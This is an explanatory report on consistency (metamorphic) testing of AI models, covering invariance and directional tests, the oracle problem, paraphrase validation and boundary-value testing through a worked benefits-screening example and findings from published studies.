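# Testing whether AI answers and explanations stay consistent when inputs change slightly

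## What a consistency test compares

A consistency test slightly changes an AI system's input and compares the output before and after the change. Software engineering researchers proposed the method in the 1990s for programs whose output was hard to check. Testers now apply it to language models, models that interpret medical images, and software agents. They may compare the answers, the reasons given for them, or both.

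*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "No" when asked whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, but "Yes" when asked whether the same image shows a collapsed lung. Pneumothorax is the medical term for a collapsed lung, so one of the answers must be wrong. A change of answer like this is called a flip. In the paper's tests, replacing a term with a synonym produced flips at a rate of 6–8%, and other kinds of rewording produced them more often.

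### The parts of a test

As an invented example, an assistant screens applications for a benefit. Under the written rule, applicants qualify if their monthly income is at most 2,000 euros and they have been resident for at least 12 months. The assistant receives the application text and returns a decision to approve or refuse, with a one-sentence reason.

One applicant writes, "I earn 1,850 euros a month and I have lived here for 14 months." The assistant approves, saying that income and residence both meet the rule. A tester then swaps the two halves of the sentence and runs it again. This time the assistant refuses, saying that the applicant has not lived here long enough.

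The applicant's sentence is the source input. The swap is the perturbation, and the sentence it produces is the altered input. Each run yields an answer (approve or refuse) and an explanation (the one-sentence reason). In this example, the assistant writes its own explanation. For other systems, a separate method computes one, for instance by scoring how much each word contributed to the decision.

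The remaining part of the test is the expectation, a statement of how the two outputs should be related, which the tester should settle before running anything. For the swap, the expectation is that the decision stays the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, write this as $f(x) = f(T(x))$, where $f$ is the system, $x$ the source input and $T$ a change that preserves meaning. A different perturbation needs a different expectation. If the tester raises the income to 2,600 euros, the approval should become a refusal. Software testers call any such rule a metamorphic relation. The explanation needs its own expectation, probably a looser one, because two reasons can cite the same condition in different words.

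Most of the human judgment in a test goes into setting the expectation. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* argues that a system supporting legal decisions should not reach a different conclusion because the information arrives in another order or because someone inserts an extra assessment step. That is a claim about what people are owed when legal decisions affect them, and testing cannot establish it. The expectation also applies to what the answers mean, not their literal wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded pairs in which "Is there X?" gets "Yes" and "Can X be ruled out?" gets "No", because those two replies agree.

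### The oracle problem

A tester could instead check every output against the right answer, but this requires a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues define this in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. Such a procedure is often missing or impractical to use, which is known as the oracle problem. When no automatic check is adequate, a person has to check the outputs.

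The benefits assistant has an oracle when the facts are clear, because a clerk can apply the rule in a few seconds. But if a freelancer earned 900 euros in March and 3,100 in April, the rule does not settle which months count, and two competent clerks might disagree. This problem comes up constantly with language models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that a summary or a piece of advice has many acceptable versions, and that the requirement behind it may be only that the system should be helpful.

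Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around the problem for ordinary programs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can readily confirm that a reported distance of 34 is the minimum. But if every link can carry traffic both ways, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$. So the tester runs the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing the true distance. Chen and colleagues note that the two runs may return different routes, since routes can tie, and that the distances need not match if some links are one-way.

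Consistency tests save labelling work. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example of squaring, where negating a number should leave its square unchanged. Once a tester has written down this rule, they can use it to check any number of generated pairs without labelled answers.

A consistency check only partly avoids the oracle problem, as two definitions from Barr and colleagues help show. Let $D$ be the check and $G$ an ideal judge that always gives the right verdict. The check is sound if everything it accepts is correct ($D \Rightarrow G$), and complete if it accepts everything correct ($G \Rightarrow D$). A consistency check is not sound, because two outputs that are wrong in the same way pass it. It is complete only if a correct system would always satisfy the expectation being tested.

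With natural language that condition often fails. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers ran more than 561,000 tests on three language models and examined 937 of the reported violations by hand. Only about 60% were genuine faults, and most of the false alarms came from the method's limits in handling language. Testers don't need to know the right answer, but they still have to judge whether two inputs should get the same one. Even when a violation is genuine, the comparison alone doesn't show which output is wrong.

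### One answer is a sample

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it and repeats. So the same text can get different replies. Suppose the assistant's probabilities on the original application are 90% for "approve" and 10% for "refuse". About ten of every hundred runs on that identical text will end in refusal. The refusal that followed the swapped sentence might therefore have come from the random draw and had nothing to do with the swap.

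Repeatability means giving the same output when the same input runs again. An assistant can be repeatable without being consistent. Suppose a tester sets the model always to take the most probable token, and approval has a 51% probability against 49% for refusal. The assistant then approves every time, but a rewording that shifts the balance by two points makes it refuse every time. An assistant can also be consistent without being repeatable. If it approves in 70% of runs whatever the wording, an applicant still can't depend on the answer. Zheng and colleagues note that even when the model always takes the most probable token, identical prompts can produce different outputs because of differences in hardware and implementation.

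To attribute changed answers to rewording, a tester has to know how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. This rate is called the noise floor. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical dilemmas, running each version ten times. The models departed from their usual decision in 3% of plain reruns and less than 9% of runs with paraphrased prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant. This does not show that the rates are equal, and 9% would be three times 3%. *JudgeSense* (2026) made the same comparison for twenty-five models that grade other models' output. In almost every case, rewording the prompt reduced agreement more than rerunning it did.

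The terminology in this area is unsettled. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" for what this report calls repeatability. It scores consistency on each task as $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on half its runs scores 0, and an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

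### Correctness, robustness and faithfulness

The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) defines consistency broadly as using language similarly in similar settings or avoiding contradictions, and finds no standard way to assess it. A narrower definition is more useful for testing, where a system is consistent if its outputs for a source input and an altered version of that input have the expected relationship. Several related properties are easy to confuse with this kind of consistency.

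Correctness is the clearest example of what a consistency test does not measure. If the benefits assistant reads "at most 2,000 euros" as "at most 1,500", it will wrongly refuse the applicant on 1,850 euros in every wording. *SecJev* (2026), which presents a family of decision models for security tasks, therefore also counts the pairs in which both answers are correct, to separate preserved correct decisions from "stable mistakes". This matters because one of its models identified types of attack on vehicles with 39% accuracy, and at that level two matching answers will often both be wrong.

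*From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) compares a model's answers to the same question in different languages. Two correct answers might come from facts the model learned separately in each language. The same wrong answer in both languages is harder to explain that way, so it is better evidence that one underlying representation produced both answers.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions depart from normal, and those conditions include more than wording. Rabanser and colleagues include tools that time out and databases that return their fields in a new order. An assistant could treat every paraphrase alike yet break down when the income register is offline. Robustness scores are usually averages, which can hide flips in individual answers. For rewording, for example, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals and cap the result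 at 1.

Such a ratio can miss changes in individual answers, as Faghih and colleagues' results show. They tested the small model Qwen-3 1.7B on 385 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wordings and when they took the majority answer across paraphrases. Yet the majority answer was wrong for a third of the questions the model first got right, and correct for 6.9% of those it first got wrong. Accuracy stayed the same because about 22 questions changed in each direction.

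An explanation is faithful if the stated reason reflects what actually determined the answer. The assistant might refuse any application with spelling mistakes but always write that the income is too high. If the sentences are reordered and the mistakes remain, the decision and the reason stay the same, so both are consistent, but the reason is unfaithful. An assistant could also refuse the swapped application because residence came first, and say so. Its explanation would then be faithful, although its decision would be inconsistent.

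A real model's answer can depend on irrelevant details of how a question is worded. Sadanandan and Behzadan found an internal feature in MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, that responds to how formally the user phrases the question. It was strongly active for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and nearly inactive for "Big heart?". In 23 of 158 cases where rephrasing flipped the answer, subtracting that feature's contribution reversed the flip. An explanation of those answers that mentioned only the X-ray would have left out part of the cause. Comparing two explanations for similarity cannot detect an omission that both share, so testers of faithfulness often check instead whether a stated reason helps someone predict the model's next answer.

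### A system that always answers "no"

Suppose the benefits assistant refuses everyone and gives the income limit as its reason. It always gives the same answer, so it passes every test in which the answer should stay the same, and rewording an application never lowers its accuracy. If 70 of every 100 applicants are ineligible, it is right 70% of the time. But the stated reason is unfaithful for every applicant, including those whose income is over the limit, because nothing in any application affected the decision.

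*Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) reports a small language model, trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, that labelled every pair "equivalent" and so scored 100% on consistency. Models that only partly ignore their input are harder to spot. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with plain grey images, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer 85.0% of the time, against 66.4% for MedGemma-4B. The 27B model was also more consistent when questions were reworded, with a flip rate of 9.4% against 18.2%. Some of its agreement on the grey images may be reasonable, since "no" is a sensible answer for both a healthy lung and a grey square. But some of its consistency under rewording probably comes from making little use of the image.

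A tester can expose a constant answer by making a change that ought to alter it. For the assistant, the tester can submit an applicant who plainly qualifies or reverse the question. A consistent assistant cannot answer "no" to both "Should this application be approved?" and "Should this application be refused?" *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reversed the question in moral dilemmas. Four models of the GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 generation were biased towards "no" strongly enough that rephrasing a dilemma could reverse their advice. Human participants did not show this bias.

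However, reversing a question does not separate three things a model does when it answers "no": it rejects something, uses a particular word and chooses an option from a particular place in the list. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these separately over 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from word and position. For several of the newest models, reversing the question made almost no difference, yet they still favored one verdict. Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text and had a separate model transcribe them. Transcribers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the cases both scored, so researchers can recover a decision without forcing it into a "yes" or a "no".

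## Which changes should keep the answer and which should alter it

Stated formally, a metamorphic relation pairs a condition on inputs with a condition on outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* gives the usual definition, where $f$ is the system under test and there are at least two inputs:

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

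If the relation $R_i$ holds between the inputs, the relation $R_o$ must hold between the outputs. For the swapped benefits application, $R_i$ is "$x_2$ states the same facts as $x_1$ in another order" and $R_o$ is $f(x_1)=f(x_2)$. This is an invariance test because $R_o$ requires the same answer. In a directional test, $R_o$ requires the answer to change in a stated way, such as from approval to refusal. In both kinds of test, the tester has found a fault only if $R_i$ really holds and $R_o$ does not.

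In 1998, testers usually did nothing more with a test once a program had passed it. In a report that year, Chen and colleagues proposed assuming that the program still had a fault and using the passed test to build new ones. One of their programs looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place. This means 18 must be fifth and 40 seventh, so the tester can search for those next. The program finds neither, because an error in one line makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half.

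In that example, the second input depends on the first output, which the formula above does not allow. A more general definition allows this, but relations for language systems rarely need it.

### CheckList and contrast sets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted metamorphic testing for language models in a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling vocabulary, names, negation or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer: a system that rates sentiment should not call "The food is not poor" negative. The paper also introduced the names of the other two types, the invariance test and the directional test. In an invariance test, changing the city in a tweet to an airline should leave the sentiment the same. In a directional test,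 adding "You are lame." should not make the sentiment more positive. The score may fall or stay the same, and only a rise counts as a failure, so a directional test does not have to require the answer to flip.

In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a location and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. Those figures are dated, but the CheckList grid is still useful. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

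*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on small edits that change the right answer. An expert makes these edits to an item from an existing test. For example, changing "two" to "three" in a true sentence about a photograph of two dogs makes the sentence false. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

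Small edits that change the answer are useful because datasets contain accidental clues. In one collection of sentence pairs, the word "cat" almost never appears where the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can score better by treating "cat" as a sign that the second sentence doesn't follow. A small edit leaves most such clues in place, so a model that relies on them gets the edited item wrong.

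Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and model scores fell on all ten, by as much as 25.7 points. They also measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. Contrast consistency was 17.3% on a grammar task built on pairs like "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". People's scores on four of the datasets fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited items were not simply harder.

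A contrast set takes more work than an invariance test because someone has to supply the right answer to each edited item. For most of the datasets, this took one to three minutes per item. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a failure reveals a fault, but a pass cannot confirm that the model is right about all other nearby inputs. Metamorphic relations have the same limitation.

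### Nine kinds of change

The 2025 study that supplied the definition above also searched 1,024 papers and extracted 191 relations from 44 of them. These relations most often require an equivalent answer, and next most often a different one. The table shows nine common kinds of change to the application "I earn 1,850 euros a month and I have lived here for 14 months", which the assistant should approve.

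| Change | Altered input | Expected decision | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "I eran 1,850 euros a month…" | Approve | Invariance |
| Synonym | "I make 1,850 euros a month…" | Approve | Invariance |
| Syntax | "My monthly income is 1,850 euros…" | Approve | Invariance |
| Layout | The two facts on separate lines | Approve | Invariance |
| Option order | Prompt offers "refuse or approve" instead of "approve or refuse" | Approve | Invariance |
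| Irrelevant text | "…My sister drove me to the office." | Approve | Invariance |
| Name or demographic detail | Signed "Amira" instead of "Anna" | Approve | Invariance |
| Number | "I earn 2,600 euros a month…" | Refuse | Directional |
| Negation | "…I have not yet lived here for 12 months." | Refuse | Directional |

All of these expectations have exceptions, and a tester who applies them mechanically will record faults that don't exist.

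A typing error should not matter if a reader can recover the intended word. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters in tweets, five sentiment systems failed 3.8% to 10.4% of the tests. But swapping the first two digits of 1,850 gives 8,150, and the assistant should then refuse. Automatic tools can also introduce too many errors. In the 2025 study, one tool changed "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" to "apitpul".

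Whether replacing a word with its synonym should change the answer depends on the task. "Tallest" and "highest" are interchangeable in a question about buildings, but a system that scores sentiment on a scale may rightly put "superb" above "great". Rearranging a sentence can also swap who does what. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means the same as "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", but "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" reverses the roles in "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" Ribeiro and colleagues gave both kinds of pair to BERT, an early language model, and asked whether the questions were duplicates. It was wrong on 65.8% of the pairs with the same meaning and 97.4% of the pairs with reversed roles.

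Spaces and line breaks carry no meaning in a letter, but they do in a table or in Python code. Changing capitals may or may not change the expected result. Of the 191 relations, one for sentiment analysis reverses the case of every letter, and the result should stay the same. Another puts the nouns and adjectives in capitals, and the sentiment should become stronger. When multiple-choice options are reordered, the tester has to compare the content of the chosen options rather than their letters, and keep an option such as "both of the above" in its original position.

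Whether a detail is irrelevant, including a demographic one, depends on the rule being applied. "I live with my sister" would matter if the rule counted household income, even though it seems as irrelevant as the sentence about the lift to the office. The benefits rule doesn't mention sex or origin, so a decision that changes with either is faulty and possibly discriminatory. But a patient's age may properly change the answer to a question about a drug dose.

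Changing a name can belong to either type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues gave models two questions about a named person and asked whether the questions were duplicates. Changing the name in both questions should not affect the answer, but BERT failed 11.8% of those tests. When the name changes in only one question, the model should answer that they are not duplicates, and BERT failed 35.1% of those tests.

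Changes to numbers can also be of either type. Raising the income from 1,850 to 1,900 euros should not change the decision, but raising it to 2,600 should, because only the larger increase crosses the limit.

Negation is the easiest change to get wrong. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) expect an added negation to reverse the answer. Their example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon". But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so the right answer to both questions is "no", and a model that answers both correctly fails the test. The benefits example has a similar problem, because an applicant who writes "I have not lived here for 14 months" might have lived there for 13, which is enough to qualify.

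### Questions whose answers nobody can check

A relation can also connect answers to several different questions, which helps when nobody can verify any single answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied this to forecasts, chess positions and legal judgments in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023).

For forecasts, the relations come from probability theory and common sense. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not must sum to one. If a model gives 70% to the event and 45% to its negation, at least one figure is wrong. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't show which, since an event with a true probability of 55% may still happen. Some quantities can only move one way: the number of people who have ever climbed Everest cannot fall, and the men's 100-metre record time cannot rise. For two events $A$ and $B$, Bayes' rule requires

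$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

because both sides equal the probability that both events happen.

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation sum to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
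| One-way quantities move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable. For negation, a strong violation means that the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. Some of GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule therefore comes from the stricter measure.

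The researchers also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation relation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Passing a test of one relation is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass tests of the others.

Even Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, can fail such checks. It rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or reflecting a position with no pawns and no castling changes nothing about the game. Yet across 200,000 such positions, these changes moved the engine's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases.

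In the legal experiment, a worse criminal record should not improve a suspect's chance of bail. Checking this doesn't require knowing who should get bail. Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 real suspects and gave GPT-3.5-turbo descriptions of each with a better or worse record. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to one version of a suspect and granted it to another with a worse record.

### False alarms at scale

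*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* describes 191 relations and applies 36 of them automatically to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and identifying how two people or things are related. Each task used 1,000 items. Outputs from GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests. The rate ranged from 12% for answering questions to 32% for identifying how people or things are related.

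Because the items came from labelled datasets, the researchers could compare the consistency check with checking answers against the labels. In about 11% of tests, the relation failed although the answer to the source input was correct, so checking that answer alone would have missed the failure. In about 27%, the relation held although the answer to the source input was wrong. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The consistency check therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers.

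The false alarms that the researchers found by hand came most often from altered inputs that had changed too much or too little for the expectation to apply. Others came from comparing the outputs. The software treated two free-text answers as equivalent if their similarity score was high enough. It often failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying that the passage gives no answer. It could also treat "son" and "successor" as contradictory answers about the relation between Charles I and Charles II, though both are true. Judging whether one sentence follows from another didn't cause this problem, because that task allows only three answers. Testers can avoid much of the problem by asking for an answer from a fixed list.

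*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool that ran these tests. The user supplies texts, a task prompt and a choice of relations, and the tool runs the tests and lists the violations. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task, so a raw count of violations means little until someone has checked a sample for each relation.

Cho and colleagues give an example in which random spaces are added to a short passage and question. The passage says that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, the question asks which geological features glaciers form, and the model may use only the passage. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces. They count "cirque" as wrong, and under the instructions it is, because the passage doesn't say that glaciers form cirques. Glaciers do form cirques in reality,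 but the test detects the inconsistency whichever answer is treated as correct.

### Whether two inputs mean the same

Invariance tests assume that the original and altered inputs call for the same answer. If an alteration accidentally changes the meaning, the test can count a correct response as a failure. These errors distort the results more when the system rarely fails, so testing a better system requires more careful checking of the altered inputs. Suppose 30 of 1,000 alterations change the meaning by accident, and the system correctly changes its answer on all 30. If its answer changes on 200 inputs in total, those 30 are 15% of the apparent failures, but if it changes on only 50, they are 60%.

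The most direct way to check whether a rewording keeps the meaning is to ask people. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), raters accepted a paraphrase only if it did not add, remove or change any key entity, relation or condition, or the intent that determines the answer. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three people independently judged 328 reworded instructions for software agents before any agent had run. They were not told which verdict would favour the benchmark. They judged that 97.3% kept the meaning, but all three belonged to the research group that built the benchmark.

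*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that a person and an automatic filter agreed 96.9% to 98.0% of the time on whether two questions "ask the exact same thing". These figures don't show how often two people agree with each other, and without that information a tester can't tell whether the hard pairs have a settled answer.

Checking by hand is slow, so most large tests also use an automatic filter. One common filter tests for entailment. A statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two statements that entail each other make the same claim. Faghih and colleagues used a model trained to estimate entailment and kept a paraphrase only if the score reached 0.75 in both directions. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, also had to judge that the two questions asked for the same information. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with the result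 in 92–98% of cases. But GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the paraphrases and was one of the models under test, so it could have approved its own mistakes. Faghih and colleagues repeated the check with several judges, and their conclusions did not change.

Such a filter has to catch changes in meaning caused by a single word. For example, "The office must refuse applicants who earn more than 2,000 euros" entails the same sentence with "may" in place of "must", because an office that must refuse is allowed to refuse. The "may" sentence does not entail the "must" sentence, because an office that may refuse is also free to approve. Checking entailment in both directions should therefore reject the pair, which could get through if only one direction were checked.

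The filter relies on a trained model's estimate of this logic, and the model could miss the difference between two nearly identical sentences. Faghih and colleagues' procedure would discard this pair anyway, because it drops any paraphrase that shares at least 80% of its words with the original, and these sentences share ten of eleven. But "The office may turn down anyone with an income above 2,000 euros" shares only four, so it would pass the overlap rule. Rejecting it would then depend on the entailment model and the judge detecting the difference made by "may".

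Banning the swap outright wouldn't work either, because "Applicants may not earn more than 2,000 euros" and "Applicants must not earn more than 2,000 euros" state the same prohibition. Questions also pose a problem in principle, since they are neither true nor false and entailment applies to them only by analogy.

Language models are convenient for checking whether a rewording keeps the original meaning, but they can be too lenient. *SECA* (2025), which searches for rewordings that make models state falsehoods, compared a language-model checker with two people. The checker accepted every rewording that either person accepted, but one person rejected 23% of the rewordings the checker accepted, and the other rejected 32%. Leniency is especially harmful in this kind of search because the search may settle on rewordings that the checker wrongly accepts.

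A model may also filter out the wrong items. According to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), benchmarks built from pairs of nearly identical sentences become easier for models when a language model replaces the human validators. This may be because the validator discards items that other models would also get wrong.

Directional tests need the opposite check, that the edit changed the meaning. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, kept an altered sentence only if its contradiction score exceeded 0.8 in both directions, and then had people judge a sample.

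### Systems that ignore a change that matters

An assistant that refuses everyone ignores its whole input. A less obvious fault is reading most of the input but overlooking the word that matters. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for this fault using 50 programming exercises from LeetCode. They changed one word at a time to alter the task, for instance from finding a maximum to finding a minimum. Models then wrote code for the altered exercise, and the researchers ran it against the tests for the original, where a pass meant the code had solved the old problem.

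Only 54% of the programs generated by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all current in mid-2025, reacted to the change, meaning that they failed the old tests. In these runs the exercise kept its original function name. When the researchers replaced that name with a neutral one, the share rose to 66%, so the models were partly relying on the name to work out the task. Following the name is not entirely unreasonable, because a prompt with "max" in the function name and "min" in the text contradicts itself.

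The 54% is a rough figure for other reasons too. Failing the old tests doesn't show that a model solved the new task, and the models already failed 8–15% of the exercises before any edit. Both make the models look more responsive than they were. But some altered exercises may have had solutions that also passed the old tests, which would make the models look less responsive.

Ismailov and Asanova also deleted words progressively, and report that 85% of programs still passed after 90% of the prompt was gone. Their description of the method leaves some doubt about the 90% figure, because if they removed 10% of the remaining text ten times, about 35% of the prompt would be left. Either way, the models wrote solutions to exercises that the prompt no longer fully described, when they might have been expected to ask what was wanted. The instructions required them to return code, which discouraged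 questions.

Training a model to ignore small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that should alter its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this with images of handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Developers often train such a model to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of the original, measured by how much the pixels differ. But changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. If the distance is large enough to include that 5, the model learns to call it a 3. If the distance is smaller, some harmless changes fall outside it and may still change the model's answer. Where pixel distance and human judgment disagree, no choice of distance prevents both errors.

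One model was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test images even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images within that limit and asked people what digits they saw. The model matched the original labels 96% of the time but the people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, it matched the people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that small changes to the pixels never change the digit.

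Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure of distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as the original task. If a measure always placed two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, anyone could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Something similar probably holds for paraphrase filters. Always distinguishing a harmless rewording from one that changes the answer would require much of the understanding that the test is meant to measure.

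### Three relations for the benefits assistant

For the benefits assistant, let $a$ be an application that clearly states a monthly income and a length of residence, and let $a'$ be an altered version. A tester could start with these relations:

1. **Same facts.** If $a'$ states the same income and residence as $a$, then $f(a') = f(a)$.
2. **Stronger case.** If $a'$ has an income no higher and a residence no shorter than $a$, and $f(a)$ is "approve", then $f(a')$ is "approve".
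3. **Broken condition.** If $a$ meets both conditions, and $a'$ differs only in having an income above 2,000 euros, then $f(a') \neq f(a)$.

The first is an invariance test and covers most of the rows in the table of changes. The second follows the bail experiment, and the tester can use it without knowing the income limit. It would be invalid for a benefit that also required a minimum income. The third is a directional test, and the tester must know the limit to use it. The same edit can also test an explanation, since someone who knows that income decided the original case should be able to predict the answer to the edited one.

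The relations catch different faults. An assistant that refuses everyone passes the first two and fails the third. An assistant that applies the rule backwards passes the first and third but fails the second, because lowering an income from 2,600 to 1,850 euros turns its approval into a refusal. An assistant that misreads the limit as 1,500 euros passes the first two, and also passes the third unless the tester starts from an applicant who earns between 1,500 and 2,000 euros.

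## Testing at the points where the decision should change

To catch an assistant that misreads the 2,000-euro limit as 1,500 euros, the tester has to choose incomes based on the limit. Software testers have had a routine for this since the early 1980s.

### The values beside a limit

The routine starts with equivalence partitioning, which divides inputs into groups that the program should treat alike. In *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) reason that a fault affecting one input in a group probably affects the others, so one test per group should be enough. The income rule creates two groups, incomes up to 2,000 euros and incomes above that. But testing one applicant from each group, say with incomes of 1,200 and 2,600 euros, would not reveal the misread limit.

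Boundary value analysis therefore adds tests at the edges of the groups. Programmers often introduce faults there, as Feldt and Dobslaw (2019) note in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*. A typical fault is the off-by-one error, such as coding "less than" where the rule says "at most". The tester tries the limit itself and the nearest value on each side, and checks the stated reason along with the decision.

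| Monthly income | Required decision | What the reason should say about income |
|---|---|---|
| 1,999 euros | Approve | It is below the limit |
| 2,000 euros | Approve | It is exactly at the limit, which the rule allows |
| 2,001 euros | Refuse | It is above the limit |

An assistant that reads "at most" as "less than" fails only the middle row. One that treats the limit as approximate may fail only the last row, and one that uses 1,500 euros as the limit fails the first two. If the form accepts cents, the tester should use 2,000.01 euros as the nearest income above the limit.

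The applicant has lived in the area for 14 months in every row, so that income alone decides the case. *DSpec2Test* (2026) describes a test generator that does much the same, fixing one variable at a boundary value and leaving the others free. Setting both income and residence to their limits would create a corner case, which is a separate kind of test.

The assistant's reasons help to locate a fault. If it refuses the applicant on 2,000 euros and writes "your income exceeds 2,000 euros", it has the rule right but the comparison wrong. If it writes "your income must be below 2,000 euros", it has the rule wrong. It might also approve the applicant "because your income is below 2,000 euros", which is a correct decision with a false reason, and a test that records only decisions would miss the error. Correct figures in an explanation don't guarantee a correct decision either. *Calculation and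 rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that models' ability to calculate and their willingness to reject a flawed design diverge near the limit.

Testers need cases on both sides of the limit, because an assistant that refuses everyone still gives the right decision at 2,001 euros. In practice, tests often cover only one side. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, automatically generated tests for customer-service agents in four domains. Their airline tests covered 75 boundaries written into the agent's instructions, tools or reference material, but tested only about 13 of them on both sides. The share tested on both sides was below a quarter in every domain, both for their method and for the earlier one they compared it with. Tests that language models write for program code also miss many boundaries. According to *Beyond Coverage and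 Mutation* (2026), such tests covered 39% of the boundaries involving empty inputs, 35% of those involving missing values and 24% of those involving negative numbers.

### Boundaries that nobody wrote down

The 2,000-euro limit is a specified boundary, since a rule states it and the tester can look it up. The 1,500-euro limit is a learned boundary, which exists only in the assistant's behaviour, so the tester has to find it by experiment. Dobslaw and colleagues make a similar distinction for ordinary programs between expected and actual boundaries, and define boundary value testing as checking whether the two coincide. A learned boundary may have no written counterpart. For example, Lin and colleagues describe an airline agent that refuses to book a flight for a past date, although its policy contains no such condition.

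To find boundaries of this kind, Feldt and Dobslaw proposed looking for two inputs that are close together but produce very different outputs. For a program $P$ and inputs $a$ and $b$, the search tries to make this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{d_o(P(a),P(b))}{d_i(a,b)}$$

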